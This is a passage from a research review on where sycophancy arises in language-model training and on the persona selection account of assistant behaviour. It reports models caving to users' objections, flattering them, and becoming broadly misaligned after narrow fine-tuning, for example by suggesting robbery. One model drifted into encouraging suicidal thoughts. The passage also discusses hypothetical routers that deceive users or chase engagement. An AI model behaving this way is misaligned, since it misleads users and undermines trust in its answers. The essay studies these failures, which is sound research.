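| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
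| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

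The 92% figure somewhat understates the effect of the later stages, because a model with no leaning would score 50% on the opinion test. If we count only the part of the score above 50%, Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint had 83% of the sycophancy measured after preference training. By the same measure, Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint had 68% of the final model's sycophancy. Most of Olmo 3's later increase, 11.7 points, came during reinforcement learning, after preference training.

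The averages in the social test also combine changes in opposite directions. One part of the test uses Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. Preference training raised the share of Olmo 3's replies that validated these writers from 74% to 88% but lowered the share that accepted their framing of the situation from 88% to 71%.

The scores for base models are much less reliable. In the social test, only 15% to 48% of their responses were coherent and relevant, and the table includes only those. When Yang and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict on the same Reddit posts, Olmo 3's base model judged the poster not at fault 99.7% of the time and SmolLM3's did so 0.2% of the time, because each almost always gave the same label regardless of the post.

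Another problem with the factual test is that the base models' high scores may be weak evidence of deference to users. These models received the conversation as plain text, and when the user's objection followed an answer, the prompt ended with "Revised Answer:". A text predictor is likely to continue that with a different answer. The comparisons between SFT and later checkpoints don't have this problem, because all of those models used their normal chat format.

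### Sycophancy from data that contains none

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Camila Blank and colleagues, 2026) had already reported a sharp rise in sycophancy during Olmo 3's preference training. The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly. A simulated user then objected in one of eleven ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% at the end of training.

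The preference data contained no obvious examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the data consisted of multi-turn conversations. In eleven cases the user corrected the assistant on a fact, but the assistant never wrongly gave in.

The data didn't favour agreement in general either. Blank and colleagues used another language model to find pairs in which exactly one answer endorsed a user's false belief, and that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. In Shapira and colleagues' account, optimisation amplifies a reward for agreement. That account can therefore explain the rise only if the reward was too subtle for the judging model to detect.

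The researchers traced most of the effect to the half of the data in which Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. When they trained the SFT checkpoint on this half alone, the model gave in 35% of the time according to the paper's text, or 38% according to its full results table. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate was 0.6%.

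The mathematics of DPO suggests why the labels matter so much. Let $p_C(y)$ be the probability that the model behind the preferred answers writes an answer $y$, and $p_R(y)$ the same for the model behind the rejected ones. Given two answers $a$ and $b$, one from each model, the odds that $a$ is the preferred one are

$$\frac{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)}{p_C(b)\,p_R(a)}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the logarithm of these odds equals the difference between the answers' rewards. The reward that fits the labels best is therefore

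$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

An answer earns a high reward if the large model is much more likely to give it than the small one, even if the large model rarely gives it. Qwen3-32B gave in to the objections 13.6% of the time, and Qwen3-0.6B gave in 0.6% of the time. By this formula, giving in has a reward of $\ln(13.6/0.6)$, or about 3.1, while holding firm has a reward of $\ln(86.4/99.4)$, or about −0.1. The trained model can therefore give in more often than either of the models it learned from, as it did here.

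This calculation assumes the training data included objections from users, which it almost never did, so the trained model must have generalised from other differences between the two models' answers. The prediction still worked fairly well. Blank and colleagues trained fifteen models on answers from different pairs of Qwen, Olmo and Llama models, and the logarithm of the ratio between each pair's rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates.

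Filtering out the 60,000 preference pairs that seemed most responsible made little difference, although the same filtering method had worked for another unwanted behaviour. Six other training methods that contrast good answers with bad ones raised the rate at least as much as DPO did. SFT on only the preferred answers raised it to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's.

The model trained on swapped labels still gave in to users, though. When the objection named a specific wrong answer, the model accepted it 82% of the time, compared with 59% for Qwen3-0.6B itself. A model may keep its answer after "Are you sure?" because it is confident or too weak to make much use of the objection. Many of the objections also included an instruction to correct the answer, so some of what a model learns from a stronger one may be to follow instructions.

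### Why two teams disagree about Olmo 3

Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised Olmo 3's factual score by only 3.3 points, whereas the rate Blank and colleagues measured more than doubled. The main reason is probably that the user always proposes a wrong answer in Yang and colleagues' test, while the objections in Blank and colleagues' main test didn't propose one. Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that proposed a wrong answer, and reported those results separately.

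| Objection | Olmo 3 7B, SFT → DPO | Tülu 3 8B, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong answer (Yang and colleagues) | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Names a wrong answer (Blank and colleagues) | 97.5% → 96.7% | 71.4% → 61.2% |
| Names no answer (Blank and colleagues) | 12.5% → 31.6% | 11.4% → 7.0% |

When the user names an answer, both teams find little change in Olmo 3 during DPO. In Blank and colleagues' version, the SFT model already gave in almost every time, so the rate could hardly rise. The increase appears only with the weaker kind of objection. Both teams find that DPO reduced Tülu 3's sycophancy on factual questions, whichever kind of objection they used.

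The tasks and filters also differ. Yang and colleagues asked for free-form answers and scored each checkpoint only on questions that checkpoint had answered correctly, so the set of questions changed from stage to stage. Blank and colleagues asked for single-letter answers and kept only questions that all 49 of their models had answered correctly. Only 7% of the original questions qualified, and most of those were simple.

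The headline findings also use different measures. Yang and colleagues measure how much of the later model's sycophancy was already present after SFT, so preference training looks unimportant if the starting rate is high. Blank and colleagues measure how much the rate grew, which makes preference training look decisive when the starting rate is low.

Tülu 3 suggests that the preference data matters more than the stage. Its developers had a GPT model judge answers from a varied pool of models, and Tülu 3's sycophancy rate fell during DPO. When Blank and colleagues kept the same prompts but replaced the answers with pairs from the large and small Qwen models, the rate rose to 27%. Claims that preference training raises or lowers sycophancy are therefore misleading unless they specify which models' answers were compared.

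### Believing a claim and giving in to an objection

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured two behaviours with different origins. A model may defer to a claim included in the prompt with the question, or it may abandon an answer it has already given. The researchers tested both behaviours in 13 checkpoints from the Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families.

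They also separated a claim's influence from the model's initial confidence. The gap is the logarithm of how many times more probable the model's own answer is than the answer in the claim. The push is the amount by which the claim reduces this gap:

$$\text{push} = \ln\frac{p_0(\text{own})}{p_0(\text{claimed})} - \ln\frac{p_1(\text{own})}{p_1(\text{claimed})}$$

Here $p_0$ is the model's probability without the claim and $p_1$ its probability with it. The model can switch to the claimed answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

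Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 20%, a gap of 1.1 in natural log probability. After post-training, the model gives them 98% and 0.5%, a gap of 5.3. If a user's claim shifts both gaps by 2 toward the wrong answer, the base model's answer changes and the post-trained model's doesn't, even though the claim influenced both equally. Counting only changed answers would therefore make it seem that post-training had removed the sycophancy.

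Yao and colleagues found that post-training made models favor their first-choice answer over their second by a margin about two to twenty times as large. The post-trained models therefore switched answers less often than their base models when a claim appeared in the prompt, even though the claims shifted their preferences no less.

Every base model also responded more to some sources than to others. For example, a professor's statement had more influence than one from a stranger who was wrong "almost every time". The researchers compared ten such differences in each base model and its finished descendants on four sets of questions, and the differences went in the same direction in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training often made them larger but rarely reversed them.

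Some of this influence evidently comes from the answer having just appeared in the text, rather than from trust. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half as much effect as the professor's statement, even though it makes no claim about which answer is correct. This is what one would expect of a text predictor.

The pattern was different in conversation, when the user replied to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers, though Qwen2.5 did so less reliably when its answer had only a small lead over the alternatives. Every post-trained checkpoint changed its answer more often than its base model, even when compared on questions where both had been equally confident.

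This change had happened by the end of SFT. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint gave in most often and DPO then reduced the rate, which matches the other two teams' results. In Olmo 2, the rate rose at each stage, including DPO. When the user instead said, "I think the answer is B", naming a wrong option, the post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, but they followed it on only 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

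Qwen2.5's finished model usually resisted the user's opinion when it had strongly favored its own answer. Several others gave in about equally often regardless of their initial confidence, which suggests that they were complying with the user rather than weighing the user's opinion as evidence. Either a habit of complying or an estimate of what the user wants could produce this pattern.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues also found the largest change at SFT, in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026). They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's suggestion, worked examples with wrong answers, or a false record of the model's own earlier answer. Four of the five base models rarely switched to the answer the cue pointed to. Among questions that Olmo 2 answered correctly without a cue, the switching rate rose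 from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT.

Gupta and colleagues' results for base models are hard to reconcile with those of Yao and colleagues, who attribute the disagreement to the difference between counting changed answers and measuring push. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yao and colleagues saw base models change their answers more often than finished models after a claim in the prompt. Some of the remaining disagreement may be because most of Gupta and colleagues' cues weren't simple claims.

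### Average sycophancy and the questions where a model gives in

Huang and Cai (2026) studied far more checkpoints in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, with 741 from 30 paths between pretraining and a finished model. They used short accounts that call for a moral judgment, such as one whose narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", then had the user disagree and asked for a second verdict.

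At the end of its first stage of pretraining, Olmo 3 dropped the planted verdict 46% of the time even after a neutral remark from the user. A study that didn't include neutral remarks as a control could mistake this ordinary instability for sycophancy.

At the end of that first stage, Olmo 3 changed its verdict 24 percentage points more often than this baseline when the user disagreed. After another 2,000 steps, the gap was 59 points. The increase came during mid-training, the later part of base training, when the developers introduced data containing instructions, and before SFT and preference training.

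The pattern differed in other models. K2-Horizon already gave in at its first available pretraining checkpoint. Apertus remained fairly steady until SFT, although its pretraining data also included some instruction-style text. In most of the families, sycophancy existed before post-training, which then raised or lowered it. Between the base model and the finished one, it typically changed by 11 points in either direction.

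Huang and Cai's base models therefore look more sycophantic in conversation than Yao and colleagues' do. Some of Huang and Cai's models are newer and were trained on more assistant-style text. A model may also abandon a verdict more easily when someone else inserted it than when the model generated it.

Averages don't show which questions make a model give in to pressure. Huang and Cai tried to predict those questions for each finished model from its earlier checkpoints, after accounting for how the checkpoints behaved without pressure. Base models were usually little help. For Tülu 3 8B, using the checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, but using a model that other developers had trained from the same base removed only 19%.

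In Olmo 3's standard assistant, the SFT checkpoint removed 53% of this error and the DPO checkpoint removed 92%, so preference training considerably changed where the model gave in, even though the average moved much less across post-training. In the peanut example, two assistants built on the same Llama model behaved very differently. When the user disagreed, the chance that Hermes 3 would change its verdict rose from 12% to 94%, while for Meta's own assistant it rose only from 49% to 60%.

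Comparing a model's average score before and after preference training can miss such changes. The average may stay the same if training makes the model firmer on arithmetic and more deferential about personal conflicts. Under the approval argument, we would expect this kind of shift if raters could check the arithmetic but not the personal advice. Huang and Cai did not test whether the changes followed raters' preferences.

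### Preference training without human approval

Preference training in the open models rarely uses people's judgements of the answers. For Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, most labels came from a GPT model or from a rule that labelled the larger model's answer as the better one. A rise in sycophancy during this stage, or the lack of one, therefore isn't evidence about whether human raters would reward it.

Swapping the labels in Olmo 3's data shows this most clearly. Preference optimisation made the model give in much more often, though no rater had approved of that behaviour. The developers labelled the larger model's answers as preferred because larger models are generally more capable, and Olmo 3 learned a tendency to back down along with the capability. An observer who saw only the finished model could easily have mistaken human approval for the cause.

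There is less evidence from training on actual human preferences, and it is older. Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy changed little overall with more RLHF steps, but their models were already so sycophantic at the start that it had little room to increase. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o update is a stronger case, but the company never published a comparison that isolated the effect of its users' ratings. None of the three combined human ratings with open data and a checkpoint from every stage.

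### Can SFT pass on habits that began with human feedback?

Human approval may still be a cause of the large increases at SFT. Yang and colleagues note that frontier models, which had gone through preference training, wrote a sizeable portion of the SFT data for the three models they studied. SFT could therefore pass on deference in the same way as published chats in pretraining data, and the increase would appear at this stage even though it began with the frontier models' RLHF.

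Blank and colleagues confirmed one link in this chain by giving Olmo 3 further SFT on the preferred answers in its preference data. The rate at which it gave in rose from 12% to 21%. Those answers came from other models and contained hardly any conversations in which a user objected to an earlier answer. Imitating an assistant's ordinary answers can therefore make a model more sycophantic in situations the data doesn't cover. The experiment doesn't show where the other models picked up the tendency.

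Of the five base models that Gupta and colleagues tested, only Qwen2.5's followed misleading cues more often than its finished version. Its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed, but they could not test this explanation.

There is also evidence that SFT can produce sycophancy that wasn't inherited from another model's answers. Google tuned the PaLM models on public collections of language tasks before ChatGPT's answers were available to copy, and the models still became more likely to repeat users' opinions. Wei and colleagues' explanation is that the models treated opinions as instructions, which could happen without learning from an earlier sycophantic model.

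Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each training text activated an internal pattern associated with agreeing with the user. The average SFT example scored about the same as the average preference example, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. For all three models, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones, so preference training did push towards the pattern.

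A set of Reddit replies with readers' votes scored lower than either kind of training data. This suggests that text people write and vote for isn't especially sycophantic by this measure. But the votes came from onlookers, who may judge differently from someone rating a chatbot's answer to their own question. The measure also responds to cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so it may partly reflect tone.

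To test whether a model can pick up sycophancy by imitating RLHF-trained assistants, researchers could start with a base model whose training text predates chatbots. They could fine-tune three copies on answers to the same prompts, the first on answers written by people, the second on answers from an assistant before RLHF, and the third on answers from the same assistant after RLHF. If the third copy gave in to users more often than the second, it would have picked up the effects of human feedback through imitation. If all three became equally sycophantic, learning to follow instructions would be the more likely cause.

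## Does later training select a character rather than install a goal?

Olmo 3 gave in to users more often after imitating answers in which an assistant hardly ever gave in, so it must have learned something more general than the habit of giving in. According to the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues proposed in February 2026, post-training examples like these teach a network what sort of character the Assistant is.

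Pretraining has already taught the network to write for many characters. Each post-training example pairs a prompt with a response, and the characters most likely to respond that way become more probable candidates for the Assistant. Bayes' rule describes the change:

$$P(c \mid x, y) = \frac{P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)}{\sum_{c'} P(y \mid x, c')\,P(c')}$$

Here $c$ is a candidate character, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and the sum is over all candidates. As an invented example, suppose there are only three candidates and training rewards lavish praise for a user's weak poem.

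| Character | Probability before | Chance of praising the poem | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid adviser | 70% | 10% | 28% |
| People-pleaser | 25% | 60% | 60% |
| Manipulator | 5% | 60% | 12% |

The manipulator has become more than twice as probable, although nobody rewarded manipulation. Behaviour on other topics changes too. If the three characters would hide bad news from a user 5%, 50% and 80% of the time, the Assistant's overall rate rises from 20% to 41%. Rewarding flattery makes the Assistant more like the kind of person who flatters, in other traits as well as in flattery.

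Gradient descent doesn't literally perform this calculation, and a single example changes a real model far less. Marks and colleagues think the strict claim that fine-tuning only updates such probabilities is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. They claim only that the Assistant's traits are a major influence on how an AI assistant behaves.

### A character with little text behind it

Examples influence a character most when it starts out vague. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that the Assistant began as a very vague character. When developers first had a network predict the replies of a helpful AI assistant, the network's training text contained no such assistant. A system message and some training in being helpful, honest and harmless left most of the personality open. Later models could fill the gaps with what people had since written about chatbots.

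Stories about AI may also shape the character a model adopts. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the line with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about AI takeover. It is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded that goal. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which Tice and colleagues added descriptions of AI systems behaving badly or well to pretraining data. The finished assistants behaved correspondingly worse or better.

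If the Assistant is this open to influence, even a slight preference among raters for answers that agree with them could shape it considerably. The same preference would have less effect on a character whom thousands of books describe as blunt.

### Somewhere the training never went

A network might instead learn to raise its score by giving whatever answer it predicts the grader will reward. On familiar prompts, its answers would be indistinguishable from those of a flattering character. But suppose raters rewarded flattery about poems, and a user now asks for a review of a contract. A flattering character would probably be too kind about the contract as well. A model trying to raise its score would be kind only if it predicted that the grader would reward kindness about contracts, and might otherwise be harsh.

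The two would also differ on responses that no person would give. If a meaningless string of symbols happened to score highly, a score-maximiser that discovered this would produce the string, but no plausible character would. A character also has traits that don't raise its score. Marks and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. That makes sense for a character based on people, but not for a system that only tries to score well.

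A character can still seek approval in the strict sense, since a people-pleaser works out what the listener wants to hear. But it would be seeking the user's approval, because a character in a conversation about a poem has no particular reason to think about the training grader.

### Narrow training that changes the whole character

The best-known evidence for persona selection comes from fine-tuning on one kind of bad behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

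Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). For each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct and incorrect answers. They fine-tuned each copy of the model on one set of answers, then tested it with 44 prompts on other subjects. Incorrect answers in any field caused broad misalignment, while correct ones didn't. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

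Those incorrect answers came from a model that the researchers had told to be wrong, so they may have carried traces of a misaligned author. Reinforcement learning passes on much less information, because the model receives only a score. Wang and colleagues rewarded another model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers, and it also became broadly misaligned. Its written reasoning sometimes described a "bad boy" persona. A score contains no description of a character, so the model probably drew on one it could already represent.

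The researchers looked for that character with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into simpler features. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity while the model processed pretraining text. Of its 2.1 million features, the one that most strongly controlled misalignment responded most to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The feature was noticeably more active even when only 5% of the training data was bad, too little for the 44 prompts to reveal any misalignment.

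*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

The new character isn't a single, consistent villain. Several of the ten most influential features in GPT-4o concerned sarcasm, and none of them alone reproduced the pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varies by question, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This fits the idea that fine-tuning draws on what the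 model learned in pretraining, though that idea doesn't require the model to have learned whole characters.

Wang and colleagues also almost eliminated the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code by training it on 120 examples of secure code. We might expect such an easy reversal if the original training had only changed which character appears, but a shallow new habit could be just as easy to remove.

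### When the prompt asks for the behaviour

If a response is evidence about the Assistant's character, the same response should mean something different when the user has requested it. Suppose the user with the weak poem had asked for lavish praise. The candid adviser might comply 90% of the time, and the other two characters 95% of the time. After this example, the three characters' probabilities are 69%, 26% and 5%, almost the same as before. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

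Developers can use this effect by adding a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leaving it out after training, a method known as inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often still used capitals.

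They also tested the method on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced later misalignment from three datasets, including the one with insecure code. A placebo prompt that described the model as a code writer but didn't mention flawed code had no such effect.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to sycophancy in a separate paper with the same main title. They trained Gemma 2B Instruct to praise users and confirm their solutions to problems about greatest common divisors. The users in the training data were always right, but the model learned to confirm wrong solutions too. Most training prompts that said the user was correct reduced this sycophancy, both on these problems and on other tasks.

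Training with prompts that asked for praise made the model praise users less later, but in most cases it agreed with wrong solutions as often as before, or more often. If training had selected a single flattering character, a request for praise should have reduced the agreement as well. Small changes in wording also had large effects. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct", and it is hard to see what that difference could imply about character.

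Inoculation may not depend on characters. Tan and colleagues suggest that the added prompt makes the response less surprising, so training changes the model less. If the prompt raises a response's probability from 10% to 90%, its loss falls from 2.3 to 0.1 before any training. That would be true whether the network represents a character or a collection of separate habits. Inoculation also doesn't erase the trait completely. After inoculation against insecure code, the prompt "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment.

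### Finding traits and characters inside the network

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which represent traits such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. As Lambert explains, their method needs only a description of the trait. It averages the network's internal activity over each of two contrasting groups of responses, and the difference between the averages is the persona vector. Researchers can add this vector to the network's activity to strengthen the trait, subtract it to weaken the trait, or track it to notice changes.

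According to Marks and colleagues, training data, system prompts and examples in a conversation shift models along these same directions. Fine-tuning on sycophantic answers may therefore work rather like a permanent instruction to be sycophantic.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. They then averaged each model's internal activity for each role and looked for the main dimension along which the roles differed. In all three models, fantastical characters were at one end of this dimension, and evaluators and consultants were at the other. The default Assistant was close to the consultants' end.

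The researchers defined the Assistant axis as the direction from the average role to the default Assistant, and it closely matched this dimension. They then steered two base models along the axis and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described helpful professionals such as therapists and consultants more often, and religious or spiritual purposes less often. The Assistant therefore seems to build on helpful human characters from pretraining.

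*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar continuity for emotions, which researchers could detect equally well in the activity of base and post-trained models. Neither result shows that post-training only selects a character, because a network could keep its old representations and still acquire new aims that use them.

Lu and colleagues also simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models stayed close to the Assistant's usual position when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In a conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

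From the outside, that failure could pass for an extreme case of sycophancy, in which the Assistant is too eager to please. The model's internal activity suggests that it had partly stopped being the Assistant. To test this, the researchers prevented activity along the axis from falling below a chosen floor:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activity in one layer of the network, $v$ is the axis, $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how Assistant-like the activity is, and $\tau$ is the floor. The method raises $\langle h, v\rangle$ to $\tau$ when it is lower and otherwise leaves the activity unchanged. This reduced the harm in the conversation with the distressed user. It also cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a harmful role, without lowering performance on four benchmarks.

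Distance from the Assistant isn't harmful in itself. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from it, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training steers models towards the Assistant but "only loosely tethers" them to it.

### Do agreement and praise come from one trait?

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether different kinds of sycophancy share a mechanism. They used simple sums and facts that the models knew, varied whether the user's claim was right, and added praise such as "You are fantastic" to some responses. They found a direction for each of three behaviours: agreeing with a wrong claim, agreeing with a right claim and praising the user.

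In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. By layer 25 the similarity had dropped to 0.07, though it later rose somewhat. Praise was largely separate from both throughout.

Steering the model towards agreement with wrong claims changed the rate of that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while neither of the other two behaviours changed by more than about 1 point. The separation was less clean in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering praise changed it by 38.8 points and changed neither kind of agreement by more than 7.9.

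The difference between the two kinds of agreement may only mean that the model represents whether the claim is true. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how their result relates to honesty and deception. The separation of praise from agreement is more informative, especially because Wichers and colleagues reduced praise without reducing agreement.

These results count against a single internal mechanism for flattery, but a flattering character doesn't need one. A warm person's smiles and offers of help have different mechanisms but tend to occur together. Training that favours a flattering character could strengthen several mechanisms at once, and suppressing only one would leave the others in place. A general persona vector for sycophancy can still work because it overlaps with the directions for several sycophantic behaviours.

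### Where the agency could lie

Even if the Assistant is a character, something else in the system could have aims. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this.

| View | What has aims | Is it enough to understand the Assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters; the network runs them as a computer runs a program | Yes |
| Router | The characters, and in a limited sense a simple mechanism that chooses between them | Not entirely |
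| Actor | A further humanlike character who plays the Assistant | Only if the actor stays faithful to the part |
| Shoggoth | The network itself, whose aims may be alien | No |

According to the RLHF Book, the most widely shared drawing of the shoggoth and its mask shows pretraining as the creature, SFT as a small human face and RLHF as a smiley on a stick. On the shoggoth view, training on human approval might improve the mask without changing what controls it.

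The router view is more relevant to approval-seeking. Suppose post-training rewards a model for keeping users engaged. The network could learn to keep several versions of the Assistant available, estimate whether the user is getting bored, and switch versions when that seems likely.

Imagine two such versions, an admirer who sincerely likes users' ideas and a critic who sincerely enjoys finding flaws in them. Half of all users have a 90% chance of continuing after each of the admirer's replies and a 50% chance after each of the critic's. The other half have the reverse chances. A user who continues with probability $s$ after each reply receives $1/(1-s)$ replies on average, which is 10 with the preferred character and 2 with the other. Either character alone would therefore average 6 replies per user, while a router that immediately gave each user their preferred character would average 10.

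Neither character tries to prolong the conversation, but the system as a whole has a drive towards engagement. If the router estimated disapproval instead of boredom, the system would seek approval in the strict sense, because an internal estimate of the user's reaction would determine its output. Researchers who examined only the characters would find a sincere admirer and a sincere critic, and would miss the system's drive.

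A router could also deceive users even if none of its characters lies. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could answer those questions as Bob, who honestly doesn't know.

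On this view, the router is crude compared with the characters, and its goal should stay close to what training rewarded. It might stop working properly in situations very different from training. Marks and colleagues present the router as a possibility and don't report finding one, but its parts are plausible because models already adapt to information about users, as the simulations with gullible users showed, and easily change character.

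### What the coin toss leaves open

In the coin-toss test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the result that led to the dice task even while completing the user's message. The test is relevant to these views but doesn't settle which is right.

Three explanations fit the numbers. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired preferences like the Assistant's. Alternatively, the network may have learned to write stories that go the way the Assistant would like, even though no character controls the plot. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits could have spread to everything the network writes.

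Other tests outside the chat format gave equally mixed results. Claude Opus 4.6 treated a plain request for a poem about cats as part of a computer file and continued the file, much as a base model might. But when Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a list of instructions for producing anthrax, it always changed the subject.

It might help to repeat the coin toss with a different character answering the user, one who dislikes dice problems. If the coin then favoured the other task, the network would probably be writing stories that suit whichever character is answering. If it still favoured dice, that explanation would look weaker, but the result could mean that the Assistant's traits had carried over or that the network has preferences of its own.

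### Aims that no character has

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour in a network that has no characters to draw on. Networks that started with random parameters have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. Enough reinforcement learning might therefore give a language model aims that don't belong to any persona.

Marks and colleagues give a reason to expect personas to persist. A pretrained network can already simulate people who pursue goals, and most post-training rewards conversation a helpful person might have, so adapting an existing character should be easier than building a new source of agency. This argument weakens as training gets longer and its tasks, such as directly running equipment in hundreds of factories, become less like anything a person does. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and the researchers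 didn't find their account less useful, though they describe this as an impression.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay sceptical of relying on personas to make superintelligence safe, accepts that persona theory predicts how easily developers can make models helpful and harmless, but describes the theory as incomplete for both current and future systems. Long training could also keep the Assistant but distort it, for example by loosening its idea of honesty until honesty no longer interferes with finishing a task. Flattery is a less likely example of an alien aim, since human writing contains many flatterers that training could adapt.

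### Could the account explain any result?

One reader of Marks and colleagues' essay objected that its supporters could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if training on such code had left models harmless, supporters could have said that the network had correctly inferred that the programmer was well-meaning but careless.

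One of the essay's authors replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness, because the code contains security flaws for no apparent reason. He added that the account predicts only that malice will become more common, not the norm. Suppose one programmer in 1,000 is malicious, and malicious programmers are 50 times as likely as others to write such code. Seeing the code then raises the probability of malice from 0.1% to about 5%. Most programmers who write such code would still be harmless, and models trained on insecure code do remain harmless most of the time.

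Some results are harder to explain without the idea that later training selects a character. For example, training a model to use archaic bird names can lead it to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, such as giving the number of US states as 38. Even the critic admitted that the opposite finding would have been difficult to explain.

Another result makes the objection look stronger. One dataset in Tan and colleagues' experiments contained only unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and training on it still caused some emergent misalignment. The researchers suggest that the model perceives malicious intent in these answers. But if even these tastes can count as malicious under the account, it could probably have explained the model staying harmless too.

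Predictions made in advance would be more convincing. Researchers could use a base model to estimate which traits accompany flattery in human writing, perhaps white lies but not arithmetic mistakes. They could then reward another model only for giving flattering feedback on poems. If the persona account is right, this model will tell more white lies in unrelated conversations, while its arithmetic stays the same. If the model had learned only to raise its score, it would tell more white lies just in the cases where it expected the grader to reward them.

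## Do trained models pursue reward, or only habits that reward strengthened?

A model could learn to aim at a high score, or it could learn habits that happened to score well. Which is more likely depends partly on how a score changes a network. Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to language models through policy-gradient methods. In the simplest version, the model writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, a grader gives it a reward $R$, and the algorithm changes the parameters by

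$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

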